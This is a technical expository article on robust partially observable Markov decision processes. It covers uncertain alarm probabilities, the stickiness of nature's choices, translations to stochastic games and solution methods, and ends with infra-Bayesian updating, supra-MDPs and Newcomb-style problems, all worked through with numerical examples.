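Suppose a machine is faulty with probability 0.2. A working machine raises a false alarm with probability 0.1, and a faulty one raises the alarm with probability $q=0.75$. After an alarm, the probability of a fault is $0.15/(0.15+0.08)=0.65$. If there is no alarm, it is $0.05/(0.05+0.72)=0.06$.

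When the agent knows the kernel, it only needs to remember its belief. If two histories lead to the same belief, any plan has the same expected future reward after either one, so the agent can treat its belief as the state of a fully observed process. This process has infinitely many states, but it satisfies a Bellman equation. Over a finite horizon, its optimal value is a convex function of the belief, because each plan's value is linear in the belief and the agent picks the best plan.

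A modeller can also make the latest observation part of the state, which turns observation probabilities into transition probabilities. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) uses this conversion to cover uncertain sensors and uncertain transitions with one model, the robust POMDP.

### One unknown behind every observation

Now suppose the agent knows only that $q$ lies between 0.6 and 0.9.

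| | $q=0.6$ | $q=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an alarm | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Chance of a fault after an alarm | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Chance of a fault after silence | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The more reliably a faulty machine raises the alarm, the stronger the evidence from an alarm and the more reassuring silence becomes. For an agent that fears faults, the worst $q$ is therefore 0.9 after an alarm and 0.6 after silence. Taking the worst case after each observation separately gives fault chances of 0.69 and 0.10, but no single $q$ produces both. With an alarm chance of 0.26, they would imply an overall fault rate of

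$$0.26\times0.692+0.74\times0.10=0.254$$

although the agent knows that the rate is 0.2.

This error can change a decision. Suppose that leaving a faulty machine running costs 1 and that a repair costs 0.65, whether or not the machine is faulty. Never repairing has an expected cost of 0.2 for every $q$. Repairing only after an alarm has an expected cost of

$$0.65\,(0.08+0.2q)+0.2\,(1-q)=0.252-0.07q$$

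which reaches 0.21 at $q=0.6$. The maximin plan is therefore never to repair. But when the alarm sounds, the highest possible chance of a fault is 0.69, so an agent that recomputes its worst case at that point pays for the repair. It abandons its plan just as the agent with the three-colour urn did.

An agent can avoid the reversal by combining the separate worst cases in advance, but then its initial calculation is wrong. It expects a cost of 0.254 if it never repairs and 0.243 if it repairs after an alarm, so it plans to repair. This plan guarantees a cost of at most 0.21 instead of 0.20.

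The uncertainty set in this example is rectangular over states, because the only unknown probability belongs to the faulty state. If the agent could see that state, $q$ would affect only what happened next. Since the agent cannot see it, $q$ also determines how likely each observation was and how strongly it indicates a fault. Epstein and Schneider's condition for dynamic consistency concerns combinations of forecasts after events the agent observes, and a set that is rectangular over hidden states does not satisfy it.

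More generally, let $\Pr_P(z)$ be the probability of observation $z$ under kernel $P$, let $b_P^z$ be the belief that follows, and let $v_P$ be the value of the rest of the agent's plan. The value of the whole plan is

$$\sum_z \Pr{}_P(z)\,v_P(b_P^z)$$

plus any immediate reward. The kernel appears in the weights, in the beliefs and in the continuation values. Nature must pick one kernel for the whole sum, whereas an agent that takes the worst case after each observation lets it pick a different one for each term.

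When the agent observes more than once, it matters whether nature may choose again between observations. Suppose the agent tests the machine twice while its condition stays the same, and hears an alarm followed by silence. If $q$ is a fixed property of the alarm, the chance of a fault is between 0.20 and 0.40. If $q$ can differ between the tests, the range widens to 0.14 to 0.50. The upper end occurs when the alarm is sensitive on the first test and insensitive on the second. In a fully observed process, letting nature choose again affects only the agent's future, but here it also affects what the agent can conclude about the present.

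### Why the set of beliefs is not enough

An agent that cannot compute a single belief could keep the set of all beliefs consistent with some kernel in the uncertainty set. *Robust Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Rasouli and Saghafian, 2018) shows that this set is sufficient for predicting what may happen next but not for choosing the best action.

In their example, a doctor has treated a patient who was either healthy or sick, and a test has given no information about which. If the patient was healthy, the treatment cost 50 and the patient stayed healthy. If the patient was sick, the treatment cost 20 and the patient recovered with probability one half. The doctor must now decide whether to treat again.

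| Highest expected cost | Treat again | Do not treat |
|---|---|---|
| From now on, if the patient was healthy | 4.5 | 5 |
| From now on, if the patient was sick | 10.25 | 10 |
| In total, if the patient was healthy | 54.5 | 55 |
| In total, if the patient was sick | 30.25 | 30 |

The doctor should not treat if only future costs count, because the worst case is 10 without treatment and 10.25 with it, but should treat if total costs count, because the worst case is then 55 without treatment and 54.5 with it. Past costs can change the choice when there are several models because they differ between models and help determine which model is worst overall. Under a single model, they add the same amount to every option and cannot affect the choice.

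Rasouli and Saghafian therefore store a second number with each possible belief, the "reward-to-reach", which is the lowest expected reward the agent can have collected on the way to that belief. This makes planning much harder. They show that nature's choices can be limited to the corners of the convex hull of the uncertainty set, but two corners in each period still give 1,024 possible sequences after ten periods.

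A belief leaves out more than past rewards. In the alarm example, the agent has neither earned nor lost anything before the alarm sounds, yet the best plan depends on what it would have lost if the alarm had stayed silent.

### When nature's choice becomes fixed

Bovy and colleagues require the modeller to state three assumptions that papers on robust POMDPs had often left implicit. The first is stickiness, which determines when nature's choice of a value becomes fixed. With full stickiness, nature sets every unknown probability once, at the start, as a static nature does, while with zero stickiness it may choose again in every period, as a dynamic nature does.

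They illustrate the options with a delivery drone. A dented blade makes it drift with an unknown but constant probability, which calls for full stickiness, while changing wind calls for zero stickiness. Partial stickiness applies if a city is still trying out positions for monitors in its no-fly zones, because the drone's chance of detection can change until the city settles on the positions and then stays fixed. Formally, the stickiness function takes an unknown probability, nature's latest observation and the agent's action, and returns 1 if the probability becomes fixed at that point.

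The second assumption is the order in which the agent and nature move within a period, which matters for the same reason as in ordinary robust decision processes. In Bovy and colleagues' example without hidden states, the agent can guarantee 150 if nature chooses first but only 30 if nature sees the agent's action first.

The third is what each side observes. The agent and nature may each receive private observations as well as public ones that both see, so nature need not know the hidden state. Nature remembers its own earlier choices and the agent's past actions.

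### A rectangular set for which static and dynamic nature differ

For ordinary processes with sa-rectangular sets, Iyengar's equivalence implies that the agent can guarantee the same return against a static nature as against a dynamic one. Bovy and colleagues construct a robust POMDP in which the two guarantees differ. In their example, a light shows red or blue with equal probability. After red, the process enters room P with probability 0.9 and room Q with probability 0.1. After blue, it always enters Q. One of two outcomes then occurs in the room. The agent sees the light but not the room or the outcome, and then picks action $a$ or $b$.

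| Room and outcome | Probability within the room | Reward for $a$ | Reward for $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, first outcome | $p$ | 200 | 0 |
| P, second outcome | $1-p$ | 0 | 100 |
| Q, first outcome | $q$ | 0 | 200 |
| Q, second outcome | $1-q$ | 100 | 0 |

Nature picks $p$ and $q$ independently, each between 0.1 and 0.9. Since each number belongs to one room, the set is sa-rectangular. If the agent takes action $a$ with probability $x$ after red and $y$ after blue, its expected reward is

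$$\begin{aligned}&0.45\,\big[200\,px+100\,(1-p)(1-x)\big]\\&+0.05\,\big[200\,q(1-x)+100\,(1-q)x\big]\\&+0.5\,\big[200\,q(1-y)+100\,(1-q)y\big]\end{aligned}$$

Against a static nature, the best plan is $x=1/3$ and $y=7/10$, which earns $66\tfrac23$ whatever $p$ and $q$ are. A dynamic nature can choose $q$ after seeing the light. The best plan against it is $x=1/3$ and $y=2/3$, which guarantees $65\tfrac12$.

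| Plan | Worst case if $q$ is fixed | Worst case if $q$ can depend on the light |
|---|---|---|
| $x=1/3,\ y=7/10$ | 66.67 | 62.67 |
| $x=1/3,\ y=2/3$ | 65.50 | 65.50 |

The first plan is a hedge because raising $q$ by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the expected reward from red and takes 0.5 from the expected reward from blue. These effects cancel if $q$ is the same after both lights. A dynamic nature instead uses 0.1 after red and 0.9 after blue, which lowers the agent's expected reward by 4. An agent that wrongly assumes $q$ changes gives up a guaranteed 1.17. If it wrongly assumes $q$ is fixed, it relies on a guarantee that does not hold.

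Iyengar's argument depends on the agent following the same rule whenever it visits a given state. In this example, the agent can reach room Q after either light, but it acts differently depending on which light it saw, because the light is its evidence of which room it is in. Nature therefore faces two different problems in the same room, and the best $q$ differs between them. If the agent could see the room, it would not need the light, and Iyengar's equivalence would apply.

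Partial stickiness can give a guarantee between those for full and zero stickiness. In a longer version of the example, where the same unknown probability can affect a path twice, Bovy and colleagues find a guarantee of 74.03 with full stickiness and 70.85 with zero stickiness. The guarantee is 71.90 with a partial form, in which the probability's value becomes fixed once nature's latest observation is consistent with it having affected a transition. Under full stickiness, nature's best strategy is to draw one of three kernels at random before play begins.

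Suilen (2026) notes in *Robust Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that zero stickiness always gives a safe lower bound, because a nature that may change its choices can also repeat them. With hidden states, however, the bound can be too low even when the uncertainty set is convex and rectangular.

### Games in which neither side sees everything

Bovy and colleagues translate the robust POMDP into a partially observable stochastic game, a stochastic game in which both players may have only partial information about the state. Each state of the game contains a hidden state of the original process and a list of the probabilities that nature has already fixed. If nature moves second, a period has three steps:

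1. The agent picks an action, which nature observes.
2. Nature picks values for the unknown probabilities that agree with the list, and adds to the list any that have become fixed.
3. Chance draws the next hidden state, and both players receive their observations.

Every policy in the robust problem corresponds to a policy in the game that earns the same return. With zero stickiness, the list stays empty and the game has finitely many states, but with full stickiness, each of nature's possible first choices starts a separate branch of the game, and there can be infinitely many branches.

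For finite horizons, Bovy and colleagues use the game to prove that the agent has an optimal policy and that its policy and nature's form a Nash equilibrium. The agent can guarantee as much by committing to a whole policy first as by responding to nature's policy. The earlier strong duality theorem needed a rectangular set, but this result also covers coupled sets because nature may now randomise over its choices and the agent has only finitely many deterministic policies over a finite horizon. The order of play within each period still matters because it changes which policies nature can choose.

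The proof does not extend to discounted rewards over an infinite horizon, and in May 2026 Suilen still listed the game semantics for that case as an open problem. Later that year, two papers established a translation for infinite horizons under narrower assumptions. The assumptions are that nature is dynamic and sees the agent's action, and that each state-action pair has its own set of rows with finitely many corners. In the game, nature chooses among these corners and reaches the other rows by randomising over them.

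*Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) studies logical goals, such as reaching a target or avoiding an obstacle forever. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards. Its translation from robust POMDPs to games preserves the whole probability distribution of the return, up to a constant factor, so it also works for an agent that maximises a risk measure such as the conditional value-at-risk. Both papers also translate games into robust POMDPs, so proofs that the games are hard apply to the robust problems too.

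The table lists some consequences when the target or threshold is part of the input. In the last column, nature sees the state but the agent may not.

| Question | Agent sees the state | Agent may not see the state |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent reach a target with probability 1? | linear time | exponential time in the worst case |
| Can it get the probability as close to 1 as it likes? | linear time | undecidable |
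| Can it reach the target with at least a given probability? | in NP and coNP | undecidable |

"Undecidable" means that no algorithm answers the question correctly for every input. If nature cannot see the whole state either, nobody knows whether the first question is decidable.

For expected discounted rewards, no algorithm can always decide whether the agent can guarantee more than a given amount, although an algorithm can approximate the best guarantee to any precision. The difficulty arises when the best guarantee exactly equals that amount, because no approximation, however close, can then settle the question. Over a finite horizon the question is decidable, but it is at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Much of this difficulty comes from the hidden states alone, since most infinite-horizon questions are undecidable even for POMDPs with known probabilities.

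### What the solution methods compute

Most algorithms for robust POMDPs follow one of two approaches. The first extends the Bellman equation to beliefs. Examples include Osogami's *Robust partially observable Markov decision process* (2015), Soroush Saghafian's ambiguous POMDPs, and the model in *Distributionally Robust Partially Observable Markov Decision Process with Moment-based Ambiguity* (2019), by Nakao, Jiang and Shen. The second searches for a policy with limited memory. Bovy and colleagues classify the belief-based methods as assuming a dynamic nature that sees the action, and the earlier finite-memory methods as assuming a static nature that chooses first.

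| Method | Main assumption | If the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| Osogami | nature may choose again in every period | the value for a fixed kernel is safe but can be too low |
| Saghafian | the problem has a fixed kernel, but the algorithm lets it change | the value can be too low or too high |
| Nakao, Jiang and Shen | the agent sees nature's past choices | the agent cannot compute its belief, and the value can be too high |
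| Finite-memory controllers | nature fixes the kernel in advance | the guarantee can fail, depending on how the method evaluates the controller |

#### Recursions on beliefs

Write $P(s,a,s',z)$ for the probability of moving to $s'$ and observing $z$. Osogami's robust Bellman equation is

$$V(b)=\max_a\min_P\sum_s b(s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s',z}P(s,a,s',z)\,V(b_P^{a,z})\Big]$$

where $b_P^{a,z}$ is the belief after action $a$ and observation $z$ under $P$. The minimum stands outside the sum over observations, so nature has to use the same $q$ after an alarm and after silence. In the alarm example, the equation gives the correct cost of 0.20.

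The kernel also affects the next belief, which makes the minimum hard to compute directly. Osogami proves that $V$ is convex in the belief if the set of possible rows for each state and action is convex. A minimax theorem then lets the algorithm work with complete plans. For each plan it stores a vector $\alpha$ with the plan's worst-case value from every hidden state. If the agent takes action $a$ now and continues with the plan $\alpha_z$ after observation $z$, the new vector is

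$$\alpha(s)=r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{P_{sa}}\sum_{s',z}P_{sa}(s',z)\,\alpha_z(s')$$

where $P_{sa}$ is the row for $s$ and $a$. The worst rows can again be found one state at a time, and $V(b)$ is the largest average of such a vector under the belief $b$. There can be infinitely many vectors, so the practical version keeps only those that are best at a chosen set of beliefs. In a small navigation problem with an unreliable sensor, it found a robust policy in 24 seconds.

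To act on the result, Osogami's agent updates its belief as if nature had chosen the worst kernel in the equation. This works in the alarm example, where the worst $q$ is 0.6. The agent's belief in a fault after an alarm is then 0.60, so it keeps to its plan not to pay 0.65 for a repair.

In the example with the lights, the same procedure can fail. After blue, action $a$ earns $100(1-q)$ and action $b$ earns $200q$. The worst $q$ is 1/3, which makes both worth 66.7. An agent that believes $q=1/3$ is indifferent and may always take $a$, which earns only 10 if $q$ is 0.9. To guarantee 66.7, it has to take $a$ with probability 2/3, but under its belief every other probability has the same expected value. The equation computes the right value against a dynamic nature, but a policy that picks one best action for each belief may not achieve it.

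The difficulty disappears if the agent can see nature's past choices. Bovy and colleagues report that Nakao, Jiang and Shen make this assumption. Such an agent knows $q$ after the fact, so it has a single correct belief and can pick the better action. Suppose $q$ can only be 0.1 or 0.9. After blue, an agent that sees $q$ can guarantee 90, while one that does not see it can guarantee only 66.7. If $q$ can take any value from 0.1 to 0.9, both can guarantee 66.7, but the agent that does not see $q$ has to randomise. The assumption is hard to meet in practice, because an agent usually observes outcomes and not the probabilities behind them.

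Saghafian's method replaces the worst case with a weighted average of the worst and best cases. Bovy and colleagues point out that his problem assumes one fixed, unknown kernel, while his algorithm lets nature choose the kernel again. Letting the kernel change makes the worst case worse and the best case better, so the average can move in either direction. Even without this mismatch, such an average is not a lower bound on the agent's reward.

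#### Policies with finite memory

A finite-state controller has a fixed number of memory states. The current memory state and observation determine the probabilities of the agent's actions and the next memory state. The agent does not need to compute a belief, so it can follow the controller without knowing which kernel nature has chosen.

*Robust Policy Synthesis for Uncertain POMDPs via Convex Optimization* (Suilen, Jansen and colleagues, 2020) computes robust policies without memory. *Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) adds memory and uses exponentially smaller optimisation problems. The later method fixes the number of memory states, combines them with the hidden states, and improves the action probabilities by solving a sequence of linear programs. It finds a locally optimal policy and a valid lower bound on the best possible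 value.

Combining memory with hidden states can change what a method assumes about nature. Suppose a controller remembers whether the light was red or blue. Room Q then appears twice in the combined model, once for each memory state. If the method evaluates the controller with ordinary robust dynamic programming, it picks the worst $q$ separately in each copy. It therefore values the plan with $x=1/3$ and $y=7/10$ at 62.67, although the plan guarantees 66.67 when $q$ is fixed. The computed value remains safe, even if the kernel changes, but the search will choose a different plan. Suilen warns in general terms that approximations in the algorithms may obscure which problem they solve.

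*Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024), by Galesloot and colleagues, presents a method that also learns what the controller should remember. The method picks one POMDP from the uncertainty set, trains a recurrent neural network (a network with memory) on it, and extracts a finite-state controller. It computes the controller's exact worst-case value with robust dynamic programming, then picks a POMDP that is unfavourable for this controller and repeats the process. Suilen reports the following worst-case expected costs, where lower is better. The first row gives the best robust cost for an agent that could see the state, which is a lower bound.

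| | Aircraft | Avoid | Evade | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sees the state | 94.2 | 18.1 | 31.2 | 17.0 |
| Convex optimisation, 3 memory states | 116.0 | 20.1 | 38.0 | 31.6 |
| Convex optimisation, 9 memory states | 116.6 | 29.5 | 39.8 | 101.1 |
| Recurrent network, median of 20 runs | 103.3 | 18.5 | 37.6 | 47.8 |

The network-based method does better on three of the four problems, though only slightly on Evade, and convex optimisation with three memory states does best on Intercept. Tripling the memory made convex optimisation worse on every problem. A larger controller can represent any policy that a smaller one can, so the extra memory evidently made good policies harder to find.

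Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025) explicitly assume a fixed kernel in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*. Their uncertainty set is a finite list of POMDPs, one of which is the true environment. Nature may only pick a complete model from the list, so the uncertainty in different states can be coupled in any way. For each candidate policy, formal verification finds the worst model on the list, and a subgradient step then improves the policy against that model. The verification step does not evaluate the policy on each model separately, so the method can handle lists of more than a hundred thousand models. In their experiments, the policies were more robust than the baselines and did better on models outside the list. Like other subgradient methods, theirs may stop at a policy that is only locally good.

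*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) starts with a finished policy instead of an uncertainty set and studies how far the observation probabilities can move before the policy's value falls below a chosen threshold. This is useful when the right size for the uncertainty set is unknown. In the alarm example, repairing after an alarm costs less than never repairing as long as $q$ is above 0.743, so the owner only has to judge whether the alarm detects at least three faults in four.

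## An update rule that counts the outcomes already ruled out

The agent with the three-colour urn plans to bet on black because black and yellow balls together make up 60 of the 90, whatever the mix. Prior-by-prior updating removes this hedge because it rescales the remaining probabilities in each model to sum to one and drops the payoff that yellow would have contributed under that model. If the agent instead leaves the probabilities unscaled and keeps a record of the payoff on yellow, it keeps to its plan without adding impossible urns to its set.

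Suppose the urn has $n$ black balls and $60-n$ yellow ones. After "not yellow", the agent leaves the chance of black at $n/90$ and the chance of red at $30/90$. It also stores $(60-n)/90$, the expected payoff from yellow when yellow pays 1. A bet on black is then worth

$$\frac{n}{90}+\frac{60-n}{90}=\frac23$$

for every $n$. A bet on red is worth $30/90+(60-n)/90=1-n/90$, which can be as low as 1/3. These are the values from before the announcement, so the agent bets on black. If yellow pays nothing, the stored number is 0. A bet on black may then be worth nothing and a bet on red is worth 1/3, so the agent bets on red, which was its plan for that game.

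### The rule in general

For each model, the agent stores a measure $m$ and a number $b$. The measure gives every history that is still possible its original, unscaled probability. The number is the expected payoff from the histories that observations have excluded. Under this model a plan $f$ is worth $m(f)+b$, where $m(f)$ is the sum of the plan's payoffs weighted by $m$. When the agent observes an event $L$ while following a plan $g$, it makes the replacement

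$$(m,\,b)\ \mapsto\ \big(m_L,\ b+m_{\neg L}(g)\big)$$

where $m_L$ and $m_{\neg L}$ are the parts of $m$ inside and outside $L$. Now take any plan $f$ that pays the same as $g$ outside $L$. Its new value is

$$m_L(f)+b+m_{\neg L}(g)=m(f)+b$$

which is its old value. This holds under every model, so the worst case does not change either, and the plan that was best in advance is still best. The argument puts no condition on the shape of the set.

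*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) calls such a pair an affine measure. After each update, the agent shifts and rescales all values so that a sure payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a sure payoff of 1 is worth 1, which does not change the ranking of plans. With a single model, the result is Bayes' rule. The update is linear, so it creates no new corners, and the agent only has to store the corners of its set. For the urn, these are the model with no black balls and the model with 60.

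The rule also preserves the plan's strict advantage in Hanany and Klibanoff's game of dividing a payment of 3 between black and red. No updated set of probabilities can do this. The plan to put 2 on black and 1 on red guarantees 1.33, an even split guarantees 1.29, and putting everything on black guarantees 1.25. After learning "not yellow", the agent still calculates these three values because the rule includes the stored payoffs from yellow. The impossibility proof does not apply to the rule because affine measures are not probability distributions.

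The central idea comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler (1993). To rank options after an event, they combined each option with the same fixed act, which sets the payoffs for outcomes outside the event, and asked which combination the agent would have preferred in advance. The ranking depends on the fixed act. If that act always pays the best possible outcome, the agent with the urn bets on black even when yellow pays nothing. The Dempster–Shafer rule produces the same reversal, and *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Pires, 2002) credits Gilboa and Schmeidler with the axioms for that rule. The reversals stop when the fixed act is the agent's own plan.

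Kosoy and Appel arrived at an equivalent rule while looking for a way to update sets of environments. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), which Appel wrote up under the name Diffractor, explains why the rule is needed. In its example, an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In the first environment it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

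Suppose the coin lands heads. Heads had probability one half in both environments, so seeing it doesn't help the agent tell them apart. Each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so prior-by-prior updating leaves the agent indifferent between the answers. The table adds what the agent would have earned after tails.

| Plan for tails | Answer after heads | First environment | Second environment | Worst case |
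|---|---|---|---|---|
| say "tails" | "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| say "tails" | "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| say "heads" | "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| say "heads" | "tails" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

An agent that would have answered correctly after tails should now say "tails", and one that would have answered wrongly should say "heads".

The same calculation works when the state is hidden. In the alarm example, leaving the machine running after an alarm costs $0.2q$. Adding the stored $0.2(1-q)$ for the case where no alarm sounds gives a total of 0.2 for every $q$. If the agent repairs the machine instead, the total, including the same stored cost, can be 0.21. The agent therefore leaves the machine running, as it planned.

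### The objection to counting what did not happen

The stored numbers summarise the past, so the agent does not need a full record of it. But as the coin example shows, the agent can compute these numbers only if it knows what it would have done on the excluded branches. It therefore still has to plan those branches beforehand, and the rule saves none of the work of comparing complete plans.

The more serious complaint is that the agent's choice still depends on what yellow would have paid. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, in *The ambiguity aversion literature*, argue that most economists would consider both this sensitivity to sunk costs and aversion to information absurd or irrational.

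The rule answers the objection about information. An agent that sticks to its advance plan can always plan to ignore an announcement, so hearing one never lowers its guarantee. The objection about sunk costs still applies, because after "not yellow" the agent bets on black only if it has paid for a reward on yellow.

The economist Mark Machina gave the standard reply in 1989. As *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility* summarises it, the agent derives its later preferences from its earlier ones by conditioning on any risk it has already borne, so its plan and its choice always coincide. Even after yellow has been ruled out, the agent still counts the chance it had of winning on yellow, because that chance helped make black the safer bet.

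This reply shows that the behaviour is coherent, but not that it benefits the agent from now on. The guarantee of 2/3 still applies to the policy as a whole, so an agent that will draw only once and cares only about the outcome that is still possible has little reason to rely on that guarantee.

### Credal sets and supra-MDPs

A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. For a single event, it gives an interval of probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.45. Infra-Bayesianism is Kosoy and Appel's theory of agents that learn with such sets. Each hypothesis is a credal set, or more generally a set of affine measures, and the agent has an ordinary prior over the hypotheses. If the true environment belongs to one of the sets, the agent can learn this and use it, while staying pessimistic about whatever the set doesn't specify. Kosoy told Filan (2021) that imprecise probability already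 existed and that the main novelty was connecting it with reinforcement learning.

Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy and Appel now recommend to newcomers over their own sequence, covers the theory's decision processes. A supra-MDP is a Markov decision process in which each state-action pair has a credal set $T(s,a)$ of distributions over next states instead of just one. The agent minimises its highest expected loss, and "supra" refers to this maximum. Nature sees the state and action, and may pick a different member of $T(s,a)$ on each visit. This is essentially an sa-rectangular robust decision process with convex sets and a dynamic nature, so the robust Bellman equation solves it and some stationary policy is optimal.

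Gelb's example is a tiger population that conservationists can protect or leave alone. With protection, it dies out in a given year with probability 0.06. Without protection, the probability is about 0.2 if a quarter of the habitat is connected and 0.08 if half of it is. Connectivity is hard to measure and changes over time, so the supra-MDP uses an interval from 0.08 to 0.2 for the unprotected population's annual extinction probability. Over ten years, the population survives with probability 0.54 if protected and between 0.11 and 0.43 if not.

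Credal sets can also be used to simplify a model, even when data is not limited. In the example, a modeller who knew the connectivity exactly could still merge the states "alive, well connected" and "alive, poorly connected" into one, and let nature choose between their transition probabilities. Any bound on the loss in the smaller model then holds in the larger one. The guarantee is weaker, but the agent has fewer states to plan for.

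### Crisp causal laws and hidden states

To describe everything an agent might face, one can start with environments. An environment is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation after any history and action. A policy $\pi$ and an environment $\mu$ together determine a distribution $\mu^\pi$ over infinite histories. A crisp causal law assigns to every policy a credal set of such distributions, which some set $E$ of environments generates:

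$$\Lambda(\pi)=\overline{\mathrm{conv}}\,\{\mu^\pi:\ \mu\in E\}$$

The right-hand side is the smallest closed convex set that contains all the $\mu^\pi$. "Crisp" means that a distribution is either in the set or not.

The theory uses laws because different sets of environments can be equivalent. Suppose one environment always shows 0, another always shows 1, and a third shows 0 if the agent takes the first action and 1 if it takes the second. For an agent that acts once and does not randomise, adding the third environment to a set containing the other two changes nothing, because whichever action the agent takes, one of the other two shows the same observation.

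A supra-POMDP is a supra-MDP with hidden states. A credal set describes the starting state, and the agent sees only an observation that depends on the current state. Every crisp causal law can be written as a supra-POMDP:

1. Collect every environment $\mu$ that is compatible with the law, meaning that $\mu^\pi$ belongs to $\Lambda(\pi)$ for every policy.
2. Let each hidden state be a pair $(\mu,h)$ of such an environment and a history.
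3. Let the process start with an empty history and an environment about which the agent knows nothing, so that nature may choose any distribution over the environments.
4. After action $a$, draw an observation $o$ with the probabilities that $\mu$ gives after $h$ and $a$. Show it to the agent and move to the state with the same $\mu$ and the longer history.

This process has the same law as the original. All the ambiguity is in the first state. Nature chooses an environment once, and that environment never changes, so the choice is fully sticky.

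The same is not true of supra-MDPs, as the one-urn game shows. The game's law has one environment for each share $p$ of red balls. A supra-POMDP can put $p$ in the hidden state, which gives the correct guarantee of 0.75. In a supra-MDP the agent sees the state, so if the state contained $p$, the agent would know what is in the urn. If the state leaves $p$ out, nature can choose a new share for the second try, and the guarantee falls to 0.19. Recording the whole history in the state does not help, because after a failed first try every share from 0.1 to 0.9 is still possible.

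A supra-POMDP has a separate uncertainty set for each pair of hidden state and action, so it is sa-rectangular over its hidden states. But it can still represent any coupling between the observed states, because the unknown they share can be part of the hidden state from the start. Rectangularity therefore excludes no environment once states may be hidden. However, a hidden state that contains an entire environment and a history usually makes the number of states infinite.

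### Environments that predict the agent's policy

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor offers the agent two boxes. The transparent one contains \$1,000. The opaque one contains \$1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. If the predictions are reliable, agents that take only the opaque box get \$1,000,000 and agents that take both get \$1,000. Causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by what it causes, still recommends taking both boxes, because the choice can't change a prediction that has already been made.

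Ordinary environments respond to the agent's actions, not to its policy. But in the maximin problem, nature chooses the environment after the agent has chosen its policy, so the worst environment can depend on the policy. Appel and Kosoy use this to represent the predictor. For every policy, their set contains an environment in which the predictor expected that policy. The agent receives an extremely high reward, called Nirvana, if it ever contradicts the prediction.

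| | One box predicted | Both boxes predicted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | \$1,000,000 | Nirvana | \$1,000,000 |
| Agent takes both | Nirvana | \$1,000 | \$1,000 |

Nature avoids Nirvana by always picking the environment with the correct prediction, so the maximin agent takes one box. If Nirvana's reward is infinite, the agent must not randomise, because a coin toss would have some chance of contradicting the prediction, whatever it was, and its expected reward would be infinite.

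*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, a later part of Gelb's sequence, uses missing probability instead. The hidden state records the predicted policy, and the process stops when the agent contradicts that prediction. The probabilities of the remaining histories then sum to less than one. The missing probability can be interpreted as the probability of a logical contradiction. It adds nothing to the agent's loss, so nature again has no reason to choose a wrong prediction.

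The value of excluded branches matters most in the counterfactual mugging problem. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for \$100. On tails, it pays the agent \$10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would have paid on heads. Suppose the coin has landed heads. If the prediction is "will pay", the agent has a stored value of \$5,000 from tails, and paying reduces the total to \$4,950. If the prediction is "will refuse", the stored value is 0, but paying would contradict the prediction. A contradiction counts as the best outcome, so this case is worth \$5,000. Paying therefore guarantees \$4,950, while refusing guarantees nothing because nature can pick the prediction "will refuse".

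The agent thus pays \$100 although it knows that the coin landed heads and that it will get nothing in return. Anyone who objected to the choice in the urn example will object more strongly here. Kosoy replied to Filan that an agent following a classical decision theory would also, if it could, commit before the toss to paying, but would need some outside device to hold it to that commitment.

An agent that follows evidential decision theory treats its actions as evidence about the world. It takes one box in Newcomb's problem but fails in other problems. Suppose a house has termites with probability 0.01, and termites would cost the owner \$1,000,000. A blackmailer knows whether the house has termites and can predict whether the owner will pay. He sends a letter asking for \$1,000 only if there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner will not. Once the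 letter arrives, paying is evidence that there are no termites, so the evidential agent pays. But paying has no effect on termites, and a policy of paying costs \$10,990 on average, while a policy of refusing, which the infra-Bayesian agent follows, costs \$10,000.

This update rule does not solve every problem of this kind. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. An agent that would do so earns \$1,000,000. But nature can choose the prediction "takes both on seeing it full", which leaves the box empty. The agent then never sees a full box, so it can never contradict the prediction. The most the agent can guarantee is therefore \$1,000, and it is indifferent about what it would do with a full box.

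The problem lacks a property called pseudocausality. Roughly, a problem has this property if every suboptimal policy differs from the optimal one in at least one situation that can occur under the suboptimal policy. Gelb gives a theorem that, for repeated problems with this property, the best loss in the supra-POMDP approaches the best loss in the original problem as the discount factor approaches 1. In the same limit, policies whose loss approaches the best in the supra-POMDP also approach the best loss in the original problem.

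A little noise restores the property. If the predictor fills the box with probability $\epsilon$ even when it expects the agent to take both boxes, a false prediction survives $n$ rounds with probability $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon=0.01$, this probability is below one per cent after 500 rounds. The agent's best policy therefore depends on how many rounds it will play.

### The first experiments

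Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent and tested it on four small problems. Each is either a single choice or a bandit, in which the agent repeatedly picks one of two arms and receives a random reward.

The first test checked the code. With one affine measure, the agent should behave like a Bayesian, and in four bandits its results matched a Bayesian agent's exactly.

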